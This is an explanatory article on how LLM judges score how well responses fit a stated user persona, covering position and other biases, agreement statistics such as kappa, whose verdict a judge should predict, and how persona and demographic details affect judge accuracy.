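# Biases of LLM judges when scoring how well a response fits a stated user persona

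## What a persona-fit score is and how a judge produces it

Large language models can adapt their responses to the person asking. To measure how well this works, many developers use a second language model as a judge. They give the judge a response and a persona, which is a written description of a user's traits, background, preferences or history. The judge then rates how well the response suits that user, and this rating is the persona-fit score.

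Suppose a user's persona reads: "Night-shift nurse, 41. Vegetarian. Rents a studio with two hobs and no oven. Likes short answers." She asks for dinners that will keep for a few days. The generic response, written to the same prompt but without any information about the user, suggests roast chicken, beef lasagne and minestrone, with a paragraph on each. The personalized response, written with the persona, suggests chickpea curry, lentil soup and bean chilli, all cooked on a hob, with one line each on how long they last in the fridge. The judge rates the generic response 5 out of 10 and the personalized one 8.

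A response that keeps the chicken and the lasagne but opens with "As a busy vegetarian nurse, you'll love these" should score no better than the generic one. A developer who relies on the judge has to check whether the judge scores it higher.

The nurse is best placed to give the verdict. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era*, that only the target user can accurately tell whether a text fits her preferences and needs. But asking her takes time and money, and developers would have to ask again after every change to the system, which Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider impractical in *PREF*. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) point out in *APM* that users read responses and do not write them, so there is usually no text that shows the ideal response for this user. Metrics such as ROUGE, which count the words a response shares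 with a reference text, can't be used without one, but a judge needs neither the user nor a reference.

### Ratings, comparisons and rubrics

In the simplest format, a rating, the judge reads one response and returns a number. In a comparison, it reads two responses, labelled A and B, and returns A, B or (if the developer allows it) a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats and their drawbacks. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, so ratings require fewer judgements when there are many systems to test. But ratings can miss small differences between two good responses, and they tend to change more than comparison verdicts do when the developer changes the judge model. The two formats mostly agree. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's ratings into comparison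 verdicts, these matched its direct comparisons 95 to 97% of the time with ties left out, but only 70% with ties counted.

Guides to the method, such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), also list a format in which the judge checks the response against a reference answer. Persona-fit tasks rarely have a reference answer, and the nearest substitute is a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge scores separately. In *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalized reasoning, one criterion is the complexity of the terminology. For a user who prefers simple language, a score of 1 means jargon far above the user's level and a score of 5 means plain terms throughout. The judge compares the response with these descriptions to choose a score. Some methods also have a model write the rubric. In Fu and colleagues' method, the model lists what matters for the question and then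 reorders the list for the user.

Whatever the format, the judge's only information about the user is what its prompt contains. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) prints the whole prompt of a persona judge. It opens with an instruction to select the response that the user would most likely prefer, followed by the user profile, the user's question, the two answers with marks showing where each starts and ends, and a fixed verdict format that a script can read. In one version, the judge must also give a certainty from 1 to 100, where anything up to 20 means that the profile offers little evidence either way. For one of the paper's datasets, the profile held nine facts, including age, religion and employment status.

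Zheng and colleagues use a general-purpose prompt that looks much like the persona prompt, but their judge decides which answer is better, considering helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities. With the persona prompt, the judge predicts which answer one person would prefer, and that person may well prefer the shallower one.

### Position bias and judging both orders

A judge that compares two responses can show position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of the slot it occupies. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 picked the answer in first place and explained that it was more detailed. When the answers were swapped, it picked the other one, now in first place, for the same reason. To measure this bias, they generated two similar answers to each opening question in their test set and had three judges compare them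 in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, although the prompt for all three included an instruction to avoid position bias.

Those models are long out of date, and the test was hard because the answers were so similar, but newer judges have the same problem. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four newer judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, each trimmed to about a tenth of its article's length. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed from 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The order doesn't affect which summary is better, so a reversal shows, without any human labels, that the judge was wrong at least once.

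The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Most of the 2023 judges leaned towards the first response. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts, and in 794 of them it chose whichever response came second both times. Zarei and colleagues found that layout also matters. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A persona at the top of the prompt might pull verdicts towards response A in the same way, but this is a guess because their experiment had no personas.

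The size of the bias also varies a lot between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far each slot's share of wins departs from one half, for 21 judges on Zheng and colleagues' questions. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The worst judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a departure of 0.192, so one slot won about 69% of the time. Running the same comparison again does not expose this bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly. A figure near zero can still hide many reversals if half of them favour the first slot and half the second, so the share of reversed verdicts is worth reporting as well.

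Zheng and colleagues also describe the usual remedy. The developer runs each comparison twice, once in each order, and counts a win only if the same response wins both times. Any other result is a tie. Another option is to run each comparison once, with the responses in random order, and rely on a large sample to average out the effect of order. Some developers use the judge's stated confidence to settle split verdicts, but this may make little difference. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared models on programming tasks for personas such as a beginner and reported similar win rates when split verdicts counted as ties.

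It is less clear whether the judge itself should be allowed to declare a tie. Dong and colleagues advised against it because their judges almost never declared one. Zarei and colleagues, using newer judges, found that a tie option combined with criterion-by-criterion reflection cut order disagreements by 44 to 65%. The newer result probably deserves more weight for current models, but only a trial with the actual persona prompt would settle the question.

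Rating one response at a time avoids the bias that comes from the order of two responses, but other effects of order remain. A rating prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour certain positions in that list. Rotating the list evens out this bias, and it brought the scores closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, while making them detectably worse in none.

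### Personalization gain

A persona-fit score of 8 means little by itself, since some judges tend to give high scores and some prompts are easy. A developer wants to know how much better the personalized response does than the generic one. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) requires a successful personalized response to improve on a generic one. This improvement, called the personalization gain, can be expressed as a score difference or a win rate. The table continues the invented case of the nurse with four more prompts, and its verdicts come from comparing the responses in both orders.

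| Prompt | Generic | Personalized | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinners that keep | 5 | 8 | +3 | Personalized wins |
| Leaving gift for a colleague | 7 | 7 | 0 | Split, so a tie |
| Stretches for a sore back | 6 | 7 | +1 | Personalized wins |
| 180 °C in Fahrenheit | 8 | 4 | −4 | Generic wins |
| A film for a night off | 6 | 7 | +1 | Personalized wins |

The differences add up to +1, so the average gain is 1/5, or 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The win rate is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, if the tie counts as half a win, and 3 out of 4, or 75%, if the tie is left out. Both measures are correct, but the improvement looks clear as a win rate and negligible as a score difference. This is because the win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, while in the average score one bad failure, a temperature conversion padded with advice for night workers, nearly cancels three modest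 improvements. A developer who reports only one of the two figures can unintentionally mislead readers.

Published work uses several variants. Spohn and colleagues report the score difference and the ratio of wins to losses. Their best method reached a ratio of 1.79, which is a win rate of about 64% without ties. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) have a judge compare generic and personalized responses in random order, then test whether the personalized share of wins differs from 50%. The nurse's results would not differ significantly from 50%, since a fair coin gives at least three heads in four throws 31% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use a five-point scale from strongly preferring the generic response to strongly preferring the personalized one, so an average above 3 is a gain.

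### Measuring agreement with people

All of this assumes that the judge's verdicts resemble those of users. The obvious check is percent agreement, the share of cases in which judge and user give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose, in another invented example, that a judge and the users themselves compare 100 pairs of responses:

| | Judge picks personalized | Judge picks generic | Total |
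|---|---|---|---|
| User prefers personalized | 78 | 8 | 86 |
| User prefers generic | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agreed with the reference labels on 80 of 100 pairs, fewer than the 86 it would have matched by always picking the personalized response. It identified two of the 14 pairs in which personalization made the response worse.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters answered independently but used each label as often as they do now. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here p_e is 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.788, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or about 0.06. If the users and the judge had each picked the two responses equally often, the same 80% agreement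 would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Real judges also show a gap between percentage agreement and kappa. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge on Zheng and colleagues' questions. It agreed with human labels 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can explain only part of this gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Their percentage leaves out the cases that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them, which may account for much of the rest.

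*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that when one label is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a judge that handles the rare cases well. It is safest to publish the full table alongside kappa.

For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The other common statistic is the Spearman correlation, which replaces each rater's scores with their ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks move together, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Say a user rates five responses 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and a judge rates the same five 7, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The rankings differ only in the order of the lowest two responses, so the correlation is 0.9. The judge's average score is 8 and the user's is 5, but the correlation doesn't reflect this inflation because it uses only ranks.

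Two judges can also give nearly the same average rating but differ in how closely their ratings track human ones. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.43 and Gemma 4 31B averaged 3.41, against a human average of 3.18, but Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and Gemma's only 0.11. The three human annotators reached a correlation of only 0.33 with one another (and a weighted kappa of 0.31), so their ratings are not a very reliable standard for evaluating a judge on this task.

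### What counts as a bias

A judge can disagree with a user without being biased. Some errors are random, and these average out over more prompts. From here on, "bias" means a score difference caused by a feature the user does not care about. A researcher can test for bias by changing only that feature and checking whether the score changes. Position is the clearest case because the order in which the judge sees responses is not part of any response. For other features, whether a score difference is a bias depends on the user. The nurse likes short answers, so a judge that marks a response down for length is scoring correctly for her, but it might be biased if it did the same for another user.

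Biases distort the comparison most when the feature that triggers them is more common in personalized responses than in generic ones. Suppose the judge in the five-prompt example adds one point whenever a response names something from the persona, which four of the five personalized responses do and none of the generic ones do. The bias adds 0.8 to the average difference, so without it the gain of 0.2 would be a loss of 0.6.

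Zheng and colleagues gave one of the first accounts of such biases in language-model judges. Besides position bias they described verbosity bias, a taste for long answers, and self-enhancement bias, a possible taste for the judge's own. Both matter for persona fit, where the list of suspects runs to four:

- A judge may reward explicit mentions, phrases that name a persona attribute, even when the substance of the response is unchanged.
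- It may reward length that does nothing for the user.
- It may reward flattery and polish, which can make a response look well suited to anyone.
- It may favour its own outputs, or those of models from the same developer's series, beyond what their quality earns.

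## Choosing whose verdict the judge should predict

Before developers can measure a judge's accuracy, they have to decide what counts as a correct verdict. They can use a first-person rating from the user who asked the question, or a third-person rating from someone else who has read the persona or the user's history. They can also use a written rubric, in which case the better response is the one that meets more of the criteria.

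These standards can give different answers. In the invented case of the nurse, suppose the rubric has three criteria: no meat, no oven and one line per dish. The chickpea curry, lentil soup and bean chilli meet all three. A stranger who reads the persona gives the response 8 out of 10. The nurse gives it 4 because she has eaten lentil soup all week and beans upset her stomach, neither of which is in the persona. A judge that gives the response an 8 agrees with the stranger and the rubric but overestimates the nurse's score by 4 points.

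Published agreement between LLM judges and people ranges from 97.5% down to no better than always guessing the same answer. Whose verdicts the researchers used and how they collected them probably explain more of this range than differences between the judges do.

### Agreement with a rubric

The highest figure comes from Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*. They started from LaMP-QA, a dataset in which each question comes with a list of about five things that the specific user wants from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question, one that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Five annotators split the 2,830 pairs between them and scored every response from 1 to 5 for general quality and for how well it met the list. The responses that followed the list averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for meeting it, depending on the subject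 area, and the others averaged between 1.44 and 1.49.

The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored the same responses with the list in its prompt. Its preference matched the annotators' in 2,758 pairs, or 97.5%. The judge scored most of the other 72 pairs as ties and contradicted the annotators in only nine.

This is good evidence that a judge can apply a checklist, but the pairs were very easy to judge. The annotators gave the list-following response the higher score in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs. When annotators complained about a response, the model used their comments to rewrite it. It did this for 156 pairs in a first round and 26 in a second, after which a final checker approved everything. Pairs in ordinary use will be harder to judge, because a generic response will meet some of the user's criteria by luck and a personalized one will miss some.

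The list itself also made a large difference. With the list and the user's history, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response 98 to 99% of the time. With neither, it reached 75.94% in its best subject area, the highest result of any model compared. Standard reward models, which are trained to score responses, became less accurate on average when given the raw history without the list. When another model first turned the history into a guessed list, they regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it. A judge that has only a persona must guess the list itself.

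Not all of that 76% reflects personalization. Ma and colleagues note that some personal criteria overlap with advice that would suit anyone. One user's list, for example, included communication with a supervisor, which is ordinary professional etiquette. The annotators also rated the list-following responses 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for general helpfulness, so a judge could gain some agreement by picking the more helpful response. Simple classifiers that saw only style features, such as the frequency of function words, told the two types of response apart 61 to 65% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, although Ma and colleagues take it as evidence that style reveals little about which type a response is.

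A judge can also follow a rubric perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences and had a judge score open-ended answers on whether the content suits the preference, whether the answer is useful, and preference awareness, which depends on whether the answer mentions the preference it uses. If a user is vegetarian, an answer that leaves out meat without saying so would lose points for preference awareness, although the user might well prefer it to one that announces the omission. Because the users are synthetic, nobody can ask them which answer they prefer.

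### Agreement with other readers

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) compared a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with people who had read the same user profile. They took questions from URS Bench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and added a profile to the judge's prompt, which the original benchmark does not do. Nine computer science graduate students made a total of 419 choices. For each choice, a student read a question, a profile and two responses, then picked the response that was more personalized and useful. The judge matched the students' majority vote in 90.14% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80.

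A kappa that high shows that the judge did not reach its score by repeating one common answer, but the study is small. If three students judged each pair, 419 choices would cover about 140 pairs, and the margin of error on the 90% would be about five points either way. Li and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed with one another. Some pairs may also have been easy to judge, since the material included responses from before and after fine-tuning, which raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 5.6 to 7.3 out of 10. Li and colleagues also had a second judge, Qwen3-235B, score the responses, and it ranked the models in almost the same order (a Spearman correlation of 0.945), though two judges can misread a profile in the same way.

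A bigger limitation is that the judge's ratings could not be compared with a real user's. Li and colleagues built the profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky, while the questions came from the participants in URS Bench. The person who asked for advice was apparently never the person in the profile, so nobody could give a first-person rating. The 90% agreement therefore means that the judge's ratings are close to those of computer science graduate students who read the same profile.

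### Agreement with the users themselves

The most detailed evidence on first-person ratings comes from *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), which presents MyScholarQA, a system that writes reports on research literature. The system infers a profile from papers a researcher selects, then proposes actions to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics. It writes the report using the actions the researcher approves.

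The researchers began with the usual offline test. They created synthetic users from real computer scientists' papers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each profile and chose between a set of personalized actions and a set of generic ones. Four different models had written the actions, and the judge preferred the personalized sets between 91.3% and 94.7% of the time. One researcher rated a sample without seeing the judge's choices and agreed with 93.3% of them, so the judge looks excellent on third-person evidence alone.

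Five researchers had already tried an early version of the system in a pilot study. They liked roughly 60% of the personalized actions and about the same share of the generic ones. This differs sharply from the judge's result, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the pilot was tiny and its users gave opinions on individual actions, whereas the judge compared whole sets. All five researchers did prefer the personalized reports to generic ones.

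Still, the judge's task was close to circular, because a model wrote the personalized actions from the profile and the judge used the same profile to decide which set matched it better. A different offline metric showed some warning signs, with personalized actions conflicting with the user's question 16 to 28% of the time, compared with about 7 to 11% for generic ones.

In the main study, 21 computer science researchers spent 90 minutes each with the system. They brought five papers and three questions of their own and talked through their reactions as they reviewed the profiles, actions and reports. The study produced 1,044 judgements, 73% favourable. One author sorted the complaints by cause, and a second checked 60 of the judgements and agreed with 90%. Nine kinds of error were common, and the offline metrics had missed all nine.

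| Output | What the user objected to | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that do not fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A claim about the user in general that is true of only some papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the field presented as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | A contrast that misrepresents the user | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow, so the report would leave out too much | 43.8% |
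| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | The wrong style or format for this user | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of an approved action ignored | 22.8% |

A careful reader might catch a few of these, such as an ignored action. Others depend on things only the user knows, such as how narrow is too narrow. Some of the rarer complaints would be even harder for a judge to predict. Users rejected accurate statements about parts of their papers they did not care about, and turned down actions because they did not trust the system to carry them out.

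Balepur and colleagues then tested whether judges could have predicted the complaints. They matched each output a user disliked with two the same user liked, one picked at random and one for its similar style. Four judges had to predict whether the user would like each output, given the same context as the user plus a definition of the error and six examples. None did significantly better than a majority-class baseline, which always gives the more common answer. Changing the number of examples or asking about satisfaction directly did not help.

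This is a poor result, but it doesn't prove that the judges had no ability to predict users' verdicts. With two liked outputs for every disliked one, a judge that always answers "liked" is right 67% of the time. A judge that correctly identifies 60% of the disliked outputs and 70% of the liked ones is also right 67% of the time, but its kappa is 0.29, so it has some ability to tell them apart. The similar-looking liked outputs also made the test harder than a random sample would have been. The study covers only one system, users from one field and judges with no special training. Balepur and colleagues suggest that a model trained on real users' verdicts might do better.

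Most researchers would not discover such a problem, because they don't ask users. Balepur and colleagues read 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Language-model judges appeared in 17 or 18 of them (the paper gives both counts), and ten of those papers checked whether the judge was reliable. Only two ran studies in which real users supplied the inputs and rated the results, one with eight users and the other with 1,233. One author found the papers by searching titles and labelled them alone, so the counts could be off by a few, but studies with real users would still be rare.

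### Users who disagree with one another

First-person ratings lose much of their value if developers average them across users, because an average hides how much users disagree. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked 94 people in the United States to rate GPT-5's responses in 90 scenarios involving private information, such as answering an email or summarizing a meeting. At least five people rated each response for helpfulness and privacy. Their agreement was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.

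Five judges from different developers then completed the same survey five times each. Across all 25 runs, alpha was 0.78. Despite this consistency, the judges were not accurate, even about the average person. The correlation between a judge's average ratings and the participants' ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, depending on the judge and the survey question.

Some of the disagreement was a matter of taste. In one scenario, GPT-5 named the user's children in a message to a childcare support network. Three participants thought this violated their privacy and two thought the names were relevant to the request, so no single score can be right for all five. In other cases, the judges made mistakes. One response was supposed to give a friend tips on finding a job but discussed another person's upcoming interview instead. Four of five participants noticed, but all five judges called the response helpful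 in every run. A persona might help a judge account for differences in taste, but it would not fix mistakes like this.

Wu and colleagues did not give their judges personas, so the study cannot show how well a persona judge would do. The participants also imagined themselves in someone else's situation, and they might rate a response about their own children differently. Some evidence suggests, though, that personas would not be enough. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which had models simulate privacy choices using the personas of real users, found that stated attitudes to privacy were not always the strongest predictor of what users did. It concludes that simulation cannot fully replace human judgements. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), which compared 13 models with 677 people, gives a more optimistic view of judges but also warns that capturing a general notion of privacy is very different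 from representing individual opinions.

Users also differ in how they rank whole models. On Chatbot Arena, users vote on pairs of responses from different models, and the site combines all the votes into one ranking. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, made a separate ranking for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04, and for 57% of users it was below 0.1. If these figures are taken at face value, the overall ranking barely predicts what a typical user prefers.

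Much of this could be noise. With 20 models in the data, a user who voted 25 times saw each model two or three times on average. A ranking based on so few votes would match the overall one poorly even if everyone had the same taste. Gârbacea and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, a method from chess in which all models start equal and gain or lose points after each vote. These gave an average correlation of 0.43. They suggest that Elo smooths away individual differences, but each user's ratings came only from that user's votes, so the correlation is hard to explain unless users share some preferences.

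A user's topics and writing style also helped to predict their Elo ratings, with 35% less error than a prediction based on the average user. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real. But the test used only 18 users, and the same 18 had guided the design of the predictor, so the true improvement is probably smaller. To separate taste from noise, one could simply split each user's votes in half and see how well the two rankings match.

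### Why the figures are so far apart

The mix of easy and hard pairs can greatly change an agreement figure. Suppose a judge agrees with users on 99% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones (invented numbers). The same judge would score 99% on a benchmark of only easy pairs, but about 72% (0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 60) on real traffic where 70% of the pairs are hard. A developer should therefore measure agreement on pairs from the actual system, including those where the generic and personalized responses are nearly equally good.

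Using majority votes also raises the judge's measured agreement. If five users compare the same pairs of responses and split three to two on every pair, a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with the vote 100% of the time, but with the individual users only 60% of the time on average. If the judge is meant to predict what each user wants, 60% is the relevant number.

A vote among third-person readers is easier to defend, because they are all trying to work out what one user would want. Voting reduces the effect of careless or random errors, but not of errors the readers share, and they are likely to share some because they all read the same persona. If the nurse's persona leaves out her trouble with beans, the readers and the judge will all recommend the chilli. The developer will count this as agreement, and adding more readers would only increase the developer's confidence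 in the wrong answer.

However, shared information does not guarantee high agreement, as the weak correlation among Zhang and colleagues' annotators shows. Clear differences between the responses probably matter as much for agreement as a common view of the user.

It is hard to tell how much each of these explanations contributes, because Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues used third-person ratings, while Balepur and colleagues collected first-person ratings of a different kind of output, with different judges. To isolate the effect of the target, researchers would need the user and several readers to rate the same responses.

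### When to use third-person ratings

Developers often cannot reach the user, for example because the product has not launched, the data comes from old conversations, or the personas are synthetic. In these cases, third-person ratings are the best available standard for overall fit, and they are much better than ratings from people who know nothing about the user.

*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) evaluated health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for users with different levels of vulnerability. Evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances rated identical responses as significantly safer than evaluators who did. This shows that the informed evaluators noticed risks the others missed, but not that they would agree with the users.

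For some questions, an informed reader may be a better standard than the user. Someone who asks for financial advice may be delighted with a plan that a professional would recognize as dangerous. Users also have to guess how helpful a response will be. Balepur and colleagues note that participants based their choices partly on what they thought the system could do, and one participant avoided complex actions until the system had shown that it understood the basics. A first-person rating is the best evidence of what the user prefers at that moment, but that preference does not always serve the user well.

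A developer can also use different standards for different parts of a response. A rubric is enough to check whether a recipe needs an oven, since that is a matter of fact. The judge should predict the verdict of an informed reader, ideally one with medical training, on whether the advice is safe for someone with the nurse's medical history, and the nurse's own verdict on whether she would enjoy the meal.

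When third-person ratings have to replace the user's own, the raters should see everything the system knew about the user and be able to answer that the persona does not settle the question. Otherwise they have to guess, and they may rely on the same stereotypes as the judge. The developer should report the judge's agreement with individual raters as well as with their majority, and should state that the ratings are third-person.

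Even a few first-person ratings are worth collecting as a check. If 30 users each rate one pair of responses and the judge agrees with 24 of them, the estimated agreement is 80%, plus or minus about 14 points. That is too imprecise to compare two good judges, but it would be enough to show that a judge with 97% agreement on a rubric agrees with real users much less often.

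## What to tell the judge about the user

A persona can be accurate and still leave out the fact the verdict depends on. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity and give the example of a doctor, whose job reveals almost nothing about their favourite drink. The invented nurse's persona is enough to rule out lasagne but contains nothing about films. When she wants a film for her night off, a judge can only guess or pick the suggestion most people would like.

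Some kinds of information about the user barely help the judge, and demographic facts can make it less accurate about the people they describe.

### How much a persona helps

In 2024, Dong and colleagues ran the test that began this line of research. They used four datasets in which the users themselves gave the correct answers. The judge read a persona and chose between two options, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for their best judge, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they call GPT-4.

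| Dataset | What the judge had to work out | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two responses the user wrote | 94.6% | not possible |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot responses the user rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two answers the user gave in a survey | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | Which of two essays about a news story the user wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

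(The paper's caption credits the last two columns to another model, Command R+, but the figures with a persona are GPT-4's, so the caption is probably a slip.)

GPT-4 averaged 72.5%, but only 65% without the Reddit set. Its creators built that set to test whether models can infer facts about a writer, such as the age of someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Only one of the two responses therefore tends to reveal a fact from the persona, and the judge just has to match that response to the persona. Dong and colleagues themselves doubt that this is real personalization.

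Only PRISM comes close to persona-fit scoring, because its users rated chatbot responses to their own prompts. Adding the persona there raised the judge's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, from 68.5% with no information about the user. The judge presumably did that well without the persona because one response was often better for almost anyone. Dong and colleagues also tested only the clearer cases, leaving out pairs that the user had rated within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Developers who have some users' verdicts can repeat this check by deleting the persona from the prompt. If accuracy hardly changes, the judge is mostly measuring general quality.

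People given the same facts did about as well as GPT-4. Dong and colleagues had three crowd workers read the persona and predict the answer in each of 300 of the survey cases. The workers' majority vote was right in 190 cases (63.3%) and GPT-4 was right in 187 (62.3%), a difference too small to favour either. This suggests that the personas were the main limit on accuracy, although the workers and the model may also have made the same wrong assumptions.

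Information about the user also helped a newer judge only slightly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, gave OpenAI's o3 different facts about the same PRISM users. It was right 62.4% of the time with no information, 63.3% with demographics, 63.2% with the user's self-description and 64.2% with the user's stated requirements for a chatbot. Accuracy was highest, at 66.2%, when the information included those requirements, the weight each user gave to qualities such as factuality and creativity, and a persona that the model inferred before scoring. The requirements may add so little because many are things everyone wants. The paper's example asks for an AI that is kind, respectful and truthful, which would rarely help a judge choose between two decent responses.

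A judge that is often wrong about individuals can still rank systems correctly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 returning PRISM participants compare four models, then had GPT-4o play each participant from their profile. The simulated users ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real ones. Their accuracy on individual judgements was far below a human self-consistency baseline, which is a fairer standard than 100% because people do not always repeat their own judgements. Such errors leave a ranking intact only if they do not systematically favour one of the systems.

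### When the judge should abstain

The judge could report low certainty when the persona doesn't contain enough information to decide. Dong and colleagues had their judges give their certainty from 1 to 100 and set a threshold of 80. GPT-4 was right in 90% of the cases that passed the threshold and 70% of the rest on PRISM, and in 80% and 60% on the survey questions. But few cases passed, with 120 of 991 on PRISM, 480 of 3,015 on the survey and 4 of 506 on the essays. Almost half the cases passed on the Reddit set, but accuracy was no higher on those than on the rest.

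Some evidence suggests that the certainty reflects how much information the persona contains. When the researchers cut the survey personas to education, location and ethnicity, the number of GPT-4's verdicts above the threshold fell from 480 to 239. When the personas included only one of these facts, the number never exceeded 26.

The same threshold gave quite different results with other judges. GPT-3.5 put 2,890 of 2,992 survey cases above 80 and was right in 57% of them, slightly less often than in the cases below 80. Command R+ put only two cases above 80.

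Overconfidence also persists. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 items from a multiple-choice legal test. When none of the options was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 0.91. A confidence threshold of 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, but according to the paper, such a threshold has to be set using labelled data. The task was legal, but a persona judge faces a similar difficulty when nothing in the persona supports either response.

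So a developer should find a threshold for each judge and persona format rather than copy the number 80. To do this, the developer can collect verdicts from some users, sort the judge's verdicts on the same pairs by stated certainty, and find the lowest threshold at which the judge is accurate enough. The developer can then test that threshold on a second set of user verdicts. If no threshold works, as with GPT-3.5, the judge's certainty is useless for this purpose.

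The developer could also have the judge name the persona fact that decides between the two responses and abstain if there is none. For the nurse, the judge could cite "no oven" when choosing between two recipes but would abstain on two films. This might work better than a number, but it needs the same check against users, and it could lead the judge to prefer whichever response mentions the fact.

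Abstentions should be reported separately from ties, because a tie means that two responses suit the user equally well, while an abstention means that the judge cannot tell. Dropping abstentions without saying so can also distort the personalization gain. In the invented five-prompt example, the average gain was 0.2 points. If the judge were certain only about the dinners (+3) and the stretches (+1), the average would rise to 2 points with the same responses, because the harmful temperature conversion would be left out. It helps to publish the share of cases the judge was certain enough to score alongside the average, and to send some of the remaining cases to real users.

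### What demographic facts do to a judge

Age, sex, race and education are easy to collect, and many personas contain little else. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether giving a judge such facts brings its ratings closer to those of the group they describe. They had 23 open-weight models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale, first without a profile and then with one or two demographic attributes in the prompt. They compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings of the same texts from 971 people whose demographics were known.

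The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings instead of averages. For instance, four men and four women rated how offensive one Reddit comment was, and both groups gave the same average rating. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive". Even with a perfect model of women's ratings, a judge could not determine which of these four women the user resembles.

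To measure fit, they calculated how much probability would have to move, and how many points along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the group's. They divided this distance by four, its largest possible value, and subtracted the result from 1, so that 1 is a perfect match.

Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding one improved 10 of 11 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. Developers generally use instruction-tuned models as judges, and for those the average effect was close to zero. That average combined gains for some groups with losses for others:

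- The fit improved for White raters, men, and people whose highest qualification was a college degree or high school.
- It got worse for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees.

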